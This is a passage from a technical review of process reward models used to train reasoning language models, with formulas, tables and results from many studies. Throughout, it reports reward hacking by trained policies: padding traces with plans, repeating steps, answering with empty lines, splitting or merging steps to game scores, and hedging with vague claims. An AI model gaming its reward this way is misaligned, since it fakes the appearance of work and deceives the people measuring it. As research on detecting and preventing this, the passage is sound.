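The fraction gives each step a share of the total weight, with larger shares for lower scores. As the temperature T approaches 0, the lowest-scoring step takes all the weight and the sum of the reweighted scores becomes the minimum. The experiments used T = 0.1, which only approximates the minimum. When all the scores are close together, the weights are nearly equal and the sum is close to an average. The sum for S2 and S3 is 0.960, and adding S1 and S4 raises it to 0.967. A little of the incentive to pad remains, although the sum can't exceed 1 however long the trace gets.

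Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two rules with a sampled solution to a problem about rotating a complex number. The sample has three planning steps followed by six solution steps, some of them wrong. The PRM they trained on PRM800K gave the wrong steps negative scores. When the rewards were summed, the returns at the planning steps were 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the returns at all six solution steps were negative, including the first, which was correct and had scored 0.90. An update on this sample therefore encourages planning and discourages solving. Under PURE, every step had a negative return, and the first incorrect step had the lowest.

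Models trained on the sum learned this. In one published response, the model listed seven steps with headings for simplifying a trigonometric expression and never calculated anything. The example also shows that negative scores for wrong steps aren't enough to prevent padding. As long as planning reliably scores well and solving risks an error, the model can expect more reward from planning.

In the main experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems. Both runs that used the sum of the step rewards collapsed at training step 25, including the one that also had some outcome rewards. By training step 80, their average score had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. The runs that used the minimum step reward stayed stable for more than 200 training steps. On one of the benchmarks, they reached the same accuracy as training with the outcome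 reward in about 30 per cent as many training steps. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, using the best saved version of each model.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward only | PRM only, minimum | PRM, minimum + outcome reward on 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

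The last column is the most useful result for a designer, because training with checked answers for only about 800 of the 8,000 problems beat training with the outcome reward on all 8,000. But the average of 53.3 depends heavily on one benchmark. On the 40 problems in AMC23, the combined reward scored 82.5 and the outcome reward 60.0, a difference of nine problems. Without AMC23, the combined reward averages 46.0 and the outcome reward 45.3. The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but more believable, because it is spread over four of the five benchmarks.

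When the PRM was the only reward, hacking returned at training step 270. The model stopped padding and instead gave responses with almost no steps. Cheng and colleagues consider some failure of this kind inevitable when training relies only on a PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that its PRM, trained without labels, led to less frequent and less severe reward hacking than a supervised one, but did not eliminate it.

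Repetition could also come back. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process reward doubled, training collapsed at step 365, a few updates after long, highly repetitive responses with correct answers first appeared. They passed the answer checker, and the PRM didn't penalise the repetition. When the researchers gave such responses no outcome reward, the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which their repetition detector couldn't catch. Repeating a correct step doesn't lower the minimum, so using the minimum doesn't counter even a small outside push towards repetition.

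### Rewards that are never positive

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) builds the ceiling into the reward model. Its conditional reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t puts the reasoning in a state from which it can't reach the right answer, given that all earlier steps were sound. The probability that the trace is still sound after step t is the product of 1 − h over all steps through t. The reward for step t is the change in the logarithm of this product, which simplifies to log(1 − h(t)).

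The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so a step can earn at most 0, and any step that earns less lowers the total. If we treat the correctness scores in the pens example as values of 1 − h, S2 and S3 together earn −0.08, and all five steps together earn −0.24. These totals are the logarithms of 0.92 and 0.79, the products of the same scores.

Zhang and colleagues compared the conditional reward with an ordinary PRM and with PQM, a reward model that learns to rank steps against each other. They used no outcome reward in these runs. Under the PRM and PQM, the reward climbed quickly, but responses grew much longer and accuracy fell. The share of two-word or three-word sequences in a response that were repeats came close to 1. One response set up a problem about an arithmetic sequence correctly, made a mistake in the last line, and then repeated "Let's solve the first 9 terms" until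 the sentence broke down into fragments. Under the conditional reward, length and repetition stayed under control and accuracy kept improving.

The trained model averaged 48.5 per cent over six benchmarks, against 36.9 for the ordinary PRM, 42.2 for PURE and 43.7 for the outcome reward alone. Some of these benchmarks are small. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, training with the conditional reward alone gave 43.3 per cent, and adding the outcome reward gave 33.3. That drop is more likely to be noise than a real disadvantage of checking answers.

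Making rewards negative is not enough. When the researchers took logarithms of the PRM and PQM scores, which makes them negative too, response length collapsed. One would expect this when every step adds a penalty and the shortest trace has the smallest total. Length also collapsed when they used the positive reward 1 − h with the conditional model, although summing positive rewards should have favoured longer responses. Something about how the conditional model learns its scores therefore seems to matter, and Zhang and colleagues credit its explicit link to the final answer.

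### Whether these repairs reward necessity

Zhang and colleagues argue that their reward measures how much each step raises or lowers the chance of a right answer. But the reward never rises above 0, so it can penalize steps that lower the chance but can't credit steps that raise it. The division in S2 and the restatement in S1 both get a reward close to 0, and the restatement gets the higher one because it is less likely to be wrong.

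The same test works for the other repairs. Without S5, the pens trace consists of a restatement, a division, a multiplication and a check. If a rule rewards necessity, deleting the division should lower the trace's reward more than deleting the restatement. The table shows each rule applied to the scores used so far, without the outcome reward.

| Rule | S2 and S3 only | S1 to S4 | S1 deleted | S2 deleted |
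|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.92 | 3.87 | 2.89 | 2.91 |
| Average | 0.960 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.970 |
| Clip at 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Minimum | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sum of logarithms | −0.08 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

Clip and the exact minimum give the trace the same score whether the division or the restatement is deleted. The other four rules score it higher without the division than without the restatement. Some of the rules no longer reward padding, and the sum of logarithms penalizes it, but none rewards the division for what it contributes.

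The table slightly understates what a PRM can do, because it holds the scores fixed. If the division were missing, a good PRM might lower the score of S3 for using a 4 that no earlier step had produced. The outcome reward would also fall if the model went on to give a wrong answer. Necessity can still affect training in these two ways, and neither depends on the choice between a sum, a minimum or a clipped score. That choice determines how much padding raises the reward. The outcome reward does most to protect the necessary steps, which may be why PURE's best results included one.

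### Penalising from the first error onward

Several methods from 2026 use a PRM or a judging model only to find the first error in a response with a wrong answer, rather than using PRM scores as amounts of reward. They then treat the text before and after that error differently. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, point out that the main PRM benchmarks also measure how well a PRM finds the first error, so a designer can check this in advance. They examined 3,000 incorrect responses from training and found that 88 per cent had at least one step before the first error. On average, the correct part, all of which GRPO would discourage, made up 34 per cent of the steps.

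They also tried restarting from these correct beginnings on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On eight problems, the model had failed 32 times in a row but succeeded at least once from a correct beginning. This comparison favors the restarts because the model got 32 new attempts from *each* beginning, so a problem with 32 failed responses could receive up to 1,024 further attempts.

Their method, VPPO, treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the first error. Every token of a correct response gets a value of 1. In an incorrect response, tokens in the rewarded beginning get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The method averages these values within each response, averages the results over the group, and subtracts that group mean from each token's value.

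Suppose all four responses in a group are wrong and each is sound for half its length. Each response has an average reward of 0.25, so the sound halves get an advantage of +0.25 and the rest get −0.25. GRPO would give every token an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing from this group. If two of the four responses are right, the group mean rises to 0.625. The correct responses then get +0.375, the sound halves of the wrong ones get −0.125, and the rest get −0.625. Training still slightly discourages the sound halves, but much less than the errors. For a model that was already strong, the researchers replaced such negative values with 0.

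VPPO had higher average accuracy across eight benchmarks than GRPO on each of three models (35.4 vs. 33.7, 38.0 vs. 36.6, and 44.8 vs. 42.9). A reward that mixed the average PRM score with the outcome did worse than GRPO on all three models, which fits the weakness of averages described above.

At a threshold of 0.8, the PRM found the exact first error in 63.2 per cent of test cases and pointed to a later step in only 7.3 per cent. Liu and colleagues treat the late cases as the harmful ones because the method then rewards a real mistake. When the PRM stops too early or finds no error, some good steps merely miss their reward.

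Even so, rewarding everything before the error increased the step count again, as the model split its reasoning into more and smaller steps. To fix this, the researchers stopped rewarding the last tokens before the error, leaving out as many as the prompt contained. That reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, though they admit that their choice of cut-off length just happened to work.

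*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious design. A stronger model first solves the problem. If its answer is right, it looks for the first mistake in each wrong response, using its own solution as a reference. The method starts from the two advantages that GRPO would give to right and wrong responses. In a wrong response, text from the first mistake onward keeps the negative advantage, while text before it gets the positive advantage multiplied by a factor λ. The method then shifts the advantages so that their average over all tokens is zero.

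Han and colleagues set λ, the bonus for the part of a wrong response before the mistake, to 0 because a positive value encouraged the model to write longer responses. In a group of two right and two wrong responses of equal length, with the mistakes halfway through, right responses then get +0.75, the part of a wrong response before the mistake gets −0.25, and everything from the mistake onward gets −1.25. They argue that the design naturally resists reward hacking, since making a mistake later is always better than making it earlier. But padding also delays a mistake, and their choice of λ suggests that the argument holds only when the part before the mistake earns no bonus.

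Cliff beat GRPO by 7 per cent on average across 12 settings. Given a verified solution to compare against, three judging models correctly decided whether a response was right in 91 to 93 of 100 cases. They placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from where human experts placed it.

Neither method addresses redundant steps in responses with right answers, where S5 gets the same positive advantage as S3, as in GRPO. *Know When to Stop* (2026) raises this point about VPPO, noting that a response can drift away from the answer, correct itself and still waste computation.

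The most direct evidence that correct early steps are not always useful comes from agents. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested giving credit to every turn before the first error in three environments, against a GRPO-style baseline. In ALFWorld, where an agent does household tasks through an ordered series of actions, success rose by 3.2 points. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the task score fell by 42 points because the agent earned credit for browsing correctly even if it bought nothing. In Search-R1, where the agent answers questions using a search engine, success fell to zero. The agent earned credit for searching but not for committing to an answer, so it never answered in 96 per cent of its attempts.

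## Splitting, merging and hedging to avoid being marked wrong

The search agent that never answered kept its process reward by avoiding the one action that could be wrong. Models that reason in writing can similarly protect their reward by splitting correct work into more steps so that a mistake counts for less, merging everything into one step, or writing steps too vague to contain an error. Which of these works depends on how the reward combines the step scores.

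### Fractions and products

Suppose a trace has four steps and the PRM marks one as wrong. If the reward is the fraction of correct steps, the trace scores 3/4. If the model spreads the same correct work over nine steps and leaves the mistake as it is, the score rises to 9/10. In general, a trace with m wrong steps out of n scores 1 − m/n, which grows with n when m is fixed. A trace with no wrong steps scores 1 at any length, so splitting helps only when the PRM is likely to flag something.

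Merging is riskier. If the model writes all four steps as one, the fraction of steps marked correct is 1 if the PRM misses the mistake and 0 if it catches it. Merging therefore beats the original 0.75 on average only if the PRM misses the mistake more than three-quarters of the time, which is possible with long steps.

A product of step scores doesn't reward padding, since every extra step that scores below 1 lowers it. But the model could merge S2 and S3 into "12 / 3 × 2 = 8". If the PRM gave this line 0.96, the same score it gave each original step, the product would rise from 0.92 to 0.96 with no change in the reasoning.

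An accurate PRM would remove that gain. The chance that both calculations are right is the chance that the division is right times the chance that the multiplication is right given the division, so the merged line should score 0.92. The product of accurate scores stays the same wherever the line breaks fall, but a fraction depends on them however good the PRM is. Real PRM scores are not that accurate. In the experiments on conditional rewards, summing the logarithms of ordinary PRM scores, which is equivalent to rewarding their product, made response length collapse.

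### Splitting and merging during training

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla et al., 2025) reports both distortions. Its PRM writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. The policy, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had first learned to enclose each step in tags, so it controlled how many steps were scored. The researchers then trained it with GRPO under four rewards. Accuracy in the table is the average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

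| Reward | Use of the step verdicts | Number of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | none directly | no distortion reported | 41.1% |
| Final verdict and fraction | 0.6 × final verdict + 0.4 × fraction of correct steps | rose steadily | lowest of the four |
| Selective advantage | cancels the advantage at steps whose verdict conflicts with it | kept rising without step penalties | 44.0% |
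| Global step reward | 0.8 × advantage from the final verdict + 0.2 × advantage from the steps | fell to one without step penalties | 41.2% |

Rahman and colleagues call the rising counts step inflation. In their example, the problem asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy's solution had 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, and both versions reached the right answer, 70. The later solution used nine lines for a conversion that had previously taken two. It also contained a new slip, listing 14 after requiring a divisor above 16 and then having to discard it. If the PRM flagged that line, the fraction would fall by 1/39, compared with 1/19 for the same slip in the shorter solution.

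Splitting can earn a large advantage under GRPO even when it raises the reward only slightly, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The fraction has a weight of 0.4, so with a positive final verdict, going from 3 of 4 to 9 of 10 raises the reward from 0.90 to 0.96. If half the responses in a group get 0.90 and half get 0.96, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as in a group where half the answers are right and half are wrong. On a problem that the policy always solves, only the fraction distinguishes one response from another.

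Selective advantage doesn't include a fraction, so its step inflation needs a different explanation. Rahman and colleagues point out that the PRM flagged few errors in long solutions, so the method had little to cancel. The formula may also contribute. Suppose the same restated question appears in eight right and eight wrong responses. GRPO gives it an advantage of +1 eight times and −1 eight times, which roughly offset each other. Selective advantage keeps the positive values but sets the negative ones to zero because the restatement is correct. Correct steps can therefore be rewarded but not penalized, even if they contribute nothing.

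The global step reward led to the opposite distortion, step reduction. Each correct step in a response of K steps earns 1/K, so a fully correct response earns 1 in total however the model divides it. The bias comes from the baseline, which is the average reward per step over the whole group. For example, if one fully correct response has a single step that earns 1 and another has four steps that earn 0.25 each, the average over all five steps is 0.4. The single step is 0.6 above this average, while each of the four steps is 0.15 below it, and these shortfalls add up to 0.6 at the first step. Training therefore favours the single-step response.

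The policy learned to put its whole solution inside one pair of tags. The PRM still judged the text in parts, but it typically marked the first part as correct, which was enough to keep the reward positive.

Rahman and colleagues attribute these last two failures to a lack of step penalties, but they do not give the penalties' form or size, so nobody can reproduce them. Selective advantage's accuracy of 44.0 per cent is also weak evidence for choosing it, since two of the three tests have only 30 problems each.

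Their main results use only the final verdict as the reward, which averaged 47.4 per cent across six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for an outcome reward. This method still needed format rules, including a ban on text after the answer. Without these rules, the policy followed each failed attempt with a problem it had made up and solved. In one case, it answered 2.5 when the correct answer was 204, then multiplied a matrix correctly and received full marks.

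### Responses with one step or none

Cheng and colleagues describe three failures from their work on PURE. One, planning without solving, came from adding up the scores. The other two left almost no steps to score.

A baseline much like the one in the global step reward led the model to write responses as a single step. For each step, the researchers subtracted the average step reward of the other responses in the group. If that average is 0.2, a response that earns 0.9 in total keeps 0.7 when written as one step but only 0.1 when written as four. Their code split responses into steps at blank lines, and the model stopped writing blank lines. In the published example, the model was asked for the median to the base of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It wrote its entire solution as one block and answered √545, or about 23, when the correct answer is 30. Calculating the baseline per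 token avoided the problem, because removing a blank line no longer changed the amount subtracted.

In the remaining case, which ended the runs that used only the PRM, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the question and the text so far, so its score can't take into account that nothing will follow. Because PURE uses the minimum step score, a single line with no mathematical error can beat a real solution that has one doubtful step. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a PRM that writes out its judgement might avoid this, but they did not test one. They relied instead on adding some outcome rewards.

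### Why a vague step is safe

Hedging means writing steps so vague that they are hard to mark wrong. For example, a model could write "Division will give the number of groups", which is true whatever it does next, instead of "12 / 3 = 4", which a grader can check and reject. The vague sentence is safer when credit depends on correctness, and existing PRMs do score such sentences highly, as they did the opening lines that merely announced a solution.

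Suppose the vague line scores 0.98, and a calculation scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets the calculation right 80 per cent of the time, writing it instead of the vague line lowers the expected step reward by 0.18. An outcome reward can make up for that loss. If the calculation raises the chance of a right answer by 0.20, as S2 does, writing it gives a higher expected total reward once the reward for a right answer exceeds 0.18 / 0.20, or 0.9.

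On a problem that the model can barely solve, it might get the key calculation right 30 per cent of the time, and attempting the calculation might raise the chance of a right answer by only 0.02. Committing then loses 0.68 in reward, so the reward for a right answer would have to be 34 to make up for it. Hedging should therefore be most common on hard problems, and an outcome reward large enough to prevent it on easy problems may be far too small on hard ones.

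### What models write under PRM rewards

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports such a shift in a model that solves problems with diagrams. The study compared plain GRPO with two ways of adding PRM scores. One added a response's average step score to its outcome reward, and the other used each step's score to scale its advantage. On 500 test problems, both methods produced shorter, less accurate responses with fewer steps than plain GRPO did. The study describes the results as "conservative analyses and concise responses".

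In one sample, three adjacent angles AOB, BOC and COD are in the ratio 2:3:4. The lines OM and ON bisect the two outer angles, and the angle between them is 84°. That angle covers half of AOB, all of BOC and half of COD, which is 1 + 3 + 2 = 6 parts, so one part is 14° and AOB is 28°. The model's first three steps noted the ratio, noted the bisectors and proposed setting up an equation. It never wrote a correct equation, and its fourth step took two ninths of 84° to get 18.66°. The first three steps are hard to fault, but the fourth, the only one with a calculation, is wrong. Scoring by the fraction of correct steps would give this response 0.75.

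The study traces the shortening to the PRM's training labels. In examples with wrong answers, steps after the first error rarely lead to a right answer, so the PRM learns to give late steps low scores. Suppose four successive steps score 0.98, 0.96, 0.90 and 0.84. The first two average 0.97 and all four average 0.92, so a response that stops after two steps scores higher. In the baseball card test, averaging rewarded repetition instead. Averaging can lengthen or shorten responses, depending on which steps the PRM overrates.

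The study's remedy uses the PRM only to reduce the reward for right answers. A right answer earns 1, or 0.5 if the PRM's score drops by at least 30 per cent between consecutive steps. A wrong answer earns 0, so a vague response earns nothing unless its answer is right. This gave about twice the improvement of plain GRPO. The model could still gain by avoiding steps that make the score drop, but only in responses that reach the right answer.

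### Whether PRMs respond to style or logic

If PRMs gave higher scores to careful-sounding prose, a model could hedge by changing its tone. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to edit existing solutions and measured how the scores of two PRMs changed. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B predicts the chance of success. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average change.

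| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the wording longer | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the wording shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected the PRMs' scores, while broken logic affected them unevenly. Removing the question hardly changed the scores from Qwen's PRM, so it often accepts a solution regardless of the question. The comparison between the two PRMs is less certain. Tiwari and colleagues say in their main text that Skywork's PRM reliably penalises unrelated questions and Qwen's largely doesn't, but the averages suggest the opposite.

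Training exposed a weakness that these edits had not revealed. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems with PRM scores as the only reward. With a smaller Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 per cent. On AIME 2025, the average score of the responses rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it. Rephrasing the trained model's responses cut their score to 0.472, so 43 per cent of the gain depended on wording alone. The other 57 per cent survived rephrasing but also came with hardly any correct answers. A PRM that is insensitive to style on ordinary text may therefore still be sensitive to it on text from a policy trained against that PRM.

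With Qwen's PRM, which rated each response by its lowest step score, the policy soon answered every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. This is the clearest published example here of a policy avoiding errors by claiming nothing. The set-up made this behavior likely, because the problems were far too hard for the policy and there was no outcome reward. A stronger model that was also rewarded for correct final answers could well behave differently.

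In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) studied why PRMs give high scores to wrong steps. In one case, a PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5. They attribute such scores to features unrelated to correctness, such as style, step length and stock phrases. They identified internal features that were unusually active or inactive on high-scoring wrong steps, and averaged out their influence on the score. When the adjusted PRM guided a search for solutions, accuracy on MATH rose by 2.9 points on average. The paper doesn't identify what the internal features represent, so it's unclear whether any of them correspond to vague wording.

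### Hedging and calibrated doubt

None of these studies counted hedge words before and after training with a PRM. Models trained this way have an incentive to hedge, but the evidence that they do is indirect. It consists of plans without calculations, cautious analyses and empty opening lines, which commit to little without using hedge words. The study of problems with diagrams was also poorly suited to such a count, because its instructions for filtering the starting model's training data excluded solutions with phrases like "let us assume". Counting the steps that introduce a new value or equation would probably reveal more than counting hedge words.

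*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) directly penalizes hedging in image captioning. It allows a number of uncertain phrases that grows with the length of the caption, and multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1) for each one beyond that. One excess phrase leaves 90.5 per cent of the reward and five leave 60.7 per cent. The penalty is meant to prevent captions from getting high scores from the judge by hedging systematically. The designers took that risk seriously, but the penalty isn't evidence of how often it occurs in reasoning.

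Penalizing uncertain phrases in a reasoning trace could also suppress calibrated doubt, which is stated uncertainty that matches the actual chance of error. "I'm not sure 481 is prime" is useful if it leads the model to try dividing by 13. Unlike "we should think about primes", it also identifies a specific claim that may be wrong.

The doubts that models already express are a weak sign that an answer is wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found hedges in 24.7 per cent of wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2 per cent. The degree of hedging distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing. These figures concern answers, and doubts about individual steps may be more or less informative.

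A reward can allow for honest doubt by scoring it below a correct claim and above a wrong one. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) does this for final answers, giving +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" when p exceeds λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 50 per cent for λ = 1 and 99 per cent for λ = 100.

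By the same reasoning, if a PRM scores vague steps at 0.98, the model gains from committing to a claim only when it is more than 98 per cent likely to be right, before any outcome reward is counted. A designer could lower this threshold by scoring steps that claim nothing at 0, perhaps using a neutral label, and giving wrong steps a negative score. But a response has only one final answer and can have any number of steps, so adding up +1 for every correct claim would again reward the model for splitting its claims.

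## Verbosity without step rewards: outcome rewards and length penalties

Models also write redundant steps when they are trained without step rewards. DeepSeek trained its reasoning models R1-Zero and R1 mainly on outcome rewards, and their reasoning traces still grew long. Anyone testing a step reward therefore needs to know how much verbosity outcome rewards produce on their own.

### Reasoning models trained without PRMs

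For mathematics, coding and logic, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. During training with this reward, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its responses lengthened steadily. Words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent, although neither part of the reward depended on length or reflection. DeepSeek had earlier tried smaller models, whose responses also lengthened but tended to be repetitive and didn't become more accurate.

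DeepSeek decided against process reward models (PRMs) because steps are hard to define in general reasoning and hard to label reliably at scale. It also expected the policy to hack any PRM, and retraining the PRM in response would have complicated the process. However, it found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding a search, and it says its own failures don't show that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

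PRMs don't seem to have become standard since then. In *Step-GRPO*, a 2026 conference paper, Li, Wang and colleagues write that commercial use of PRMs in reinforcement learning remains limited compared with GRPO-style methods. They blame reward hacking and the number of rollouts needed, which can be over 20 times higher for step-level supervision than for checking final answers. Their claim about commercial use is weak evidence of what the largest labs do now, because they cite only two sources for it, one from 2022.

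Rewards for whole solutions can cause verbosity even more directly. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a language model as a judge to rate each complete solution 0, 0.5 or 1 for the quality of its reasoning. When this rating was the only reward, accuracy on a set of olympiad problems first rose to 44.0 per cent. Then responses became much longer because the judge rated verbose ones more highly, and accuracy fell to 2.4 per cent as the reward reached its maximum.

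### The same credit for every token

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, regardless of how the response reached its answer. Tan and colleagues point out that a lucky guess gets as much credit as a rigorous derivation.

An outcome reward reinforces steps that appear more often in right responses than in wrong ones, even if those steps did nothing to produce the answer. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to the pens question, and the four right ones each get an advantage of +1 and the four wrong ones −1. A restatement that appears in all eight isn't reinforced, because the advantages cancel. But if three right responses and one wrong one include a backwards check, the advantages at the check add up to +2, so training makes checking more likely, even if all three right responses had the answer before they checked it.

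When all eight responses are right, every advantage is zero, and this happens more often as a model improves. In one of Tan and colleagues' runs, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 per cent. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that a right answer earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000. Models can therefore keep giving long-winded answers to easy questions.

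### GRPO's length bias

Some of the extra length may come from GRPO's formula. The common version averages over the tokens of each response, which divides each token's advantage by the length of the response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this discourages long wrong responses less than short ones. In a wrong response with an advantage of −1, each token counts for −0.002 if the response has 500 tokens, but only −0.0005 if it has 2,000. Among right responses, the same division favours the short ones.

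*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and supports it with an experiment on another fine-tuning method. Training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training only on right ones.

Liu and colleagues call their correction Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It replaces the response's own length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never solves. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions with each method. Responses kept getting longer under GRPO even as the reward levelled off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong responses substantially shorter on the test problems, without hurting accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends the change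 when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

Dr. GRPO's correction is less useful against redundant steps in correct responses. GRPO's division by length favours short correct responses and long incorrect ones, and Dr. GRPO removes both preferences. Switching to Dr. GRPO should therefore shorten incorrect responses, but there is no reason to expect it to remove redundant steps from correct ones, such as S1, S4 and S5 in the pens trace.

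Liu and colleagues found the same bias in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, because the code includes the division even though PPO's formula doesn't. A designer therefore has to check the code as well as the name of the method. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the bias may have contributed to R1-Zero's growing responses, but this is uncertain because *DeepSeek-R1* gives a version of the GRPO formula without the division. Some of R1-Zero's habits also came before reinforcement learning, since its base model already wrote "wait" and proposed checking its work when they gave it MATH questions.

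### How much of a trace comes after the answer

Researchers use the term "overthinking" for reasoning beyond what a problem needs. Chen, Xu and colleagues (*Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, 2024) measured it by dividing each response into "solutions", stretches of text that each state an answer. When they asked the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview to add 2 and 3, it wrote 13 solutions in 901 tokens. The first solution was correct and took 39 tokens.

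They defined two measures of efficiency:

- Outcome efficiency is the share of a response's tokens up to the first right answer, averaged over all problems. A problem with no right answer counts as 0. For 2 plus 3, it is 39/901, or 4.3 per cent.
- Process efficiency is the share of tokens in solutions that use a new strategy, whether or not they are right. GPT-4o grouped the 13 solutions into seven strategies, and the first solution of each group together had 323 tokens, which gives 35.8 per cent.

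The table gives averages on three test sets, from elementary school problems (ASDIV) to competition problems (MATH500).

| Model and test set | Solutions | Tokens | Outcome efficiency | Process efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, ASDIV | 3.5 | 742 | 41.9% | 66.5% |
| QwQ, GSM8K | 3.1 | 773 | 50.7% | 67.6% |
| QwQ, MATH500 | 3.2 | 2,408 | 52.3% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, ASDIV | 4.5 | 845 | 45.9% | 64.3% |
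| DeepSeek-R1, GSM8K | 4.3 | 1,056 | 48.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MATH500 | 4.3 | 2,704 | 51.0% | 66.2% |

In more than 92 per cent of responses that contained a right answer, the first solution was correct. The models also wrote more solutions for easier problems. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and 3.9 on the two hardest, although hard problems took more tokens overall. DeepSeek acknowledges that R1 overthinks simple questions.

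Neither measure shows whether a step was necessary. If the five steps of the pens trace were equally long, its outcome efficiency would be 60 per cent, because the answer first appears in S3, and the restatement in S1 would count as efficient. Process efficiency could credit S4, since GPT-4o treated a reverse check of 2 plus 3 as a new strategy. Both measures also rely on hindsight, because a model that has just written its first answer has no confirmation that the answer is right.

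Studies from 2026 find the same pattern in newer open models. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) looked for the earliest step at which a model's trial answer matched its final answer. Across five models, 41 to 52 per cent of tokens came after that step, with the share exceeding half in the strongest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) repeatedly probed partial traces for answers to find a similar point in each. Across its six models, including GPT-OSS-20B, an average of 64.3 per cent of thinking tokens came after that point. The share was 78.8 per cent on MATH and 61.4 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In *DyCon* (2026), a judging model typically found the first right answer within the first third to half of the steps.

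These percentages aren't directly comparable, because each study chose a different reference point. An early answer that matches the final one may also be wrong. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) measures from the first verifiably right answer and explicitly does not assume that everything after it is redundant. The other figures likewise show how much text could be redundant, and the true amount is probably smaller.

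### Penalising the length of the whole response

The simplest remedy is to pay less for longer right answers. In the reward that Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, propose, a wrong answer earns 0 and a right answer earns:

1 − α × sigmoid((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the correct responses to the same question, so a long answer to a hard problem isn't compared with a short answer to an easy one. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.15, a correct response of average length earns 0.925, one a standard deviation longer earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.96. A correct response always earns more than an incorrect one, regardless of length.

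This reward doesn't distinguish between S1 and S3 in the pens trace. Suppose each step has 20 tokens, and correct responses average 80 tokens with a standard deviation of 20. The table compares the full trace with two shortened ones, using the chances of success from the original example and assuming that dropping S1 doesn't change them.

| Trace | Tokens | Chance of answering 8 | Reward if right (α = 0.15) | Average reward (α = 0.15) | Average reward (α = 0.4) |
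|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 to S5 | 100 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| S2 and S3 | 40 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| S1 and S2 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

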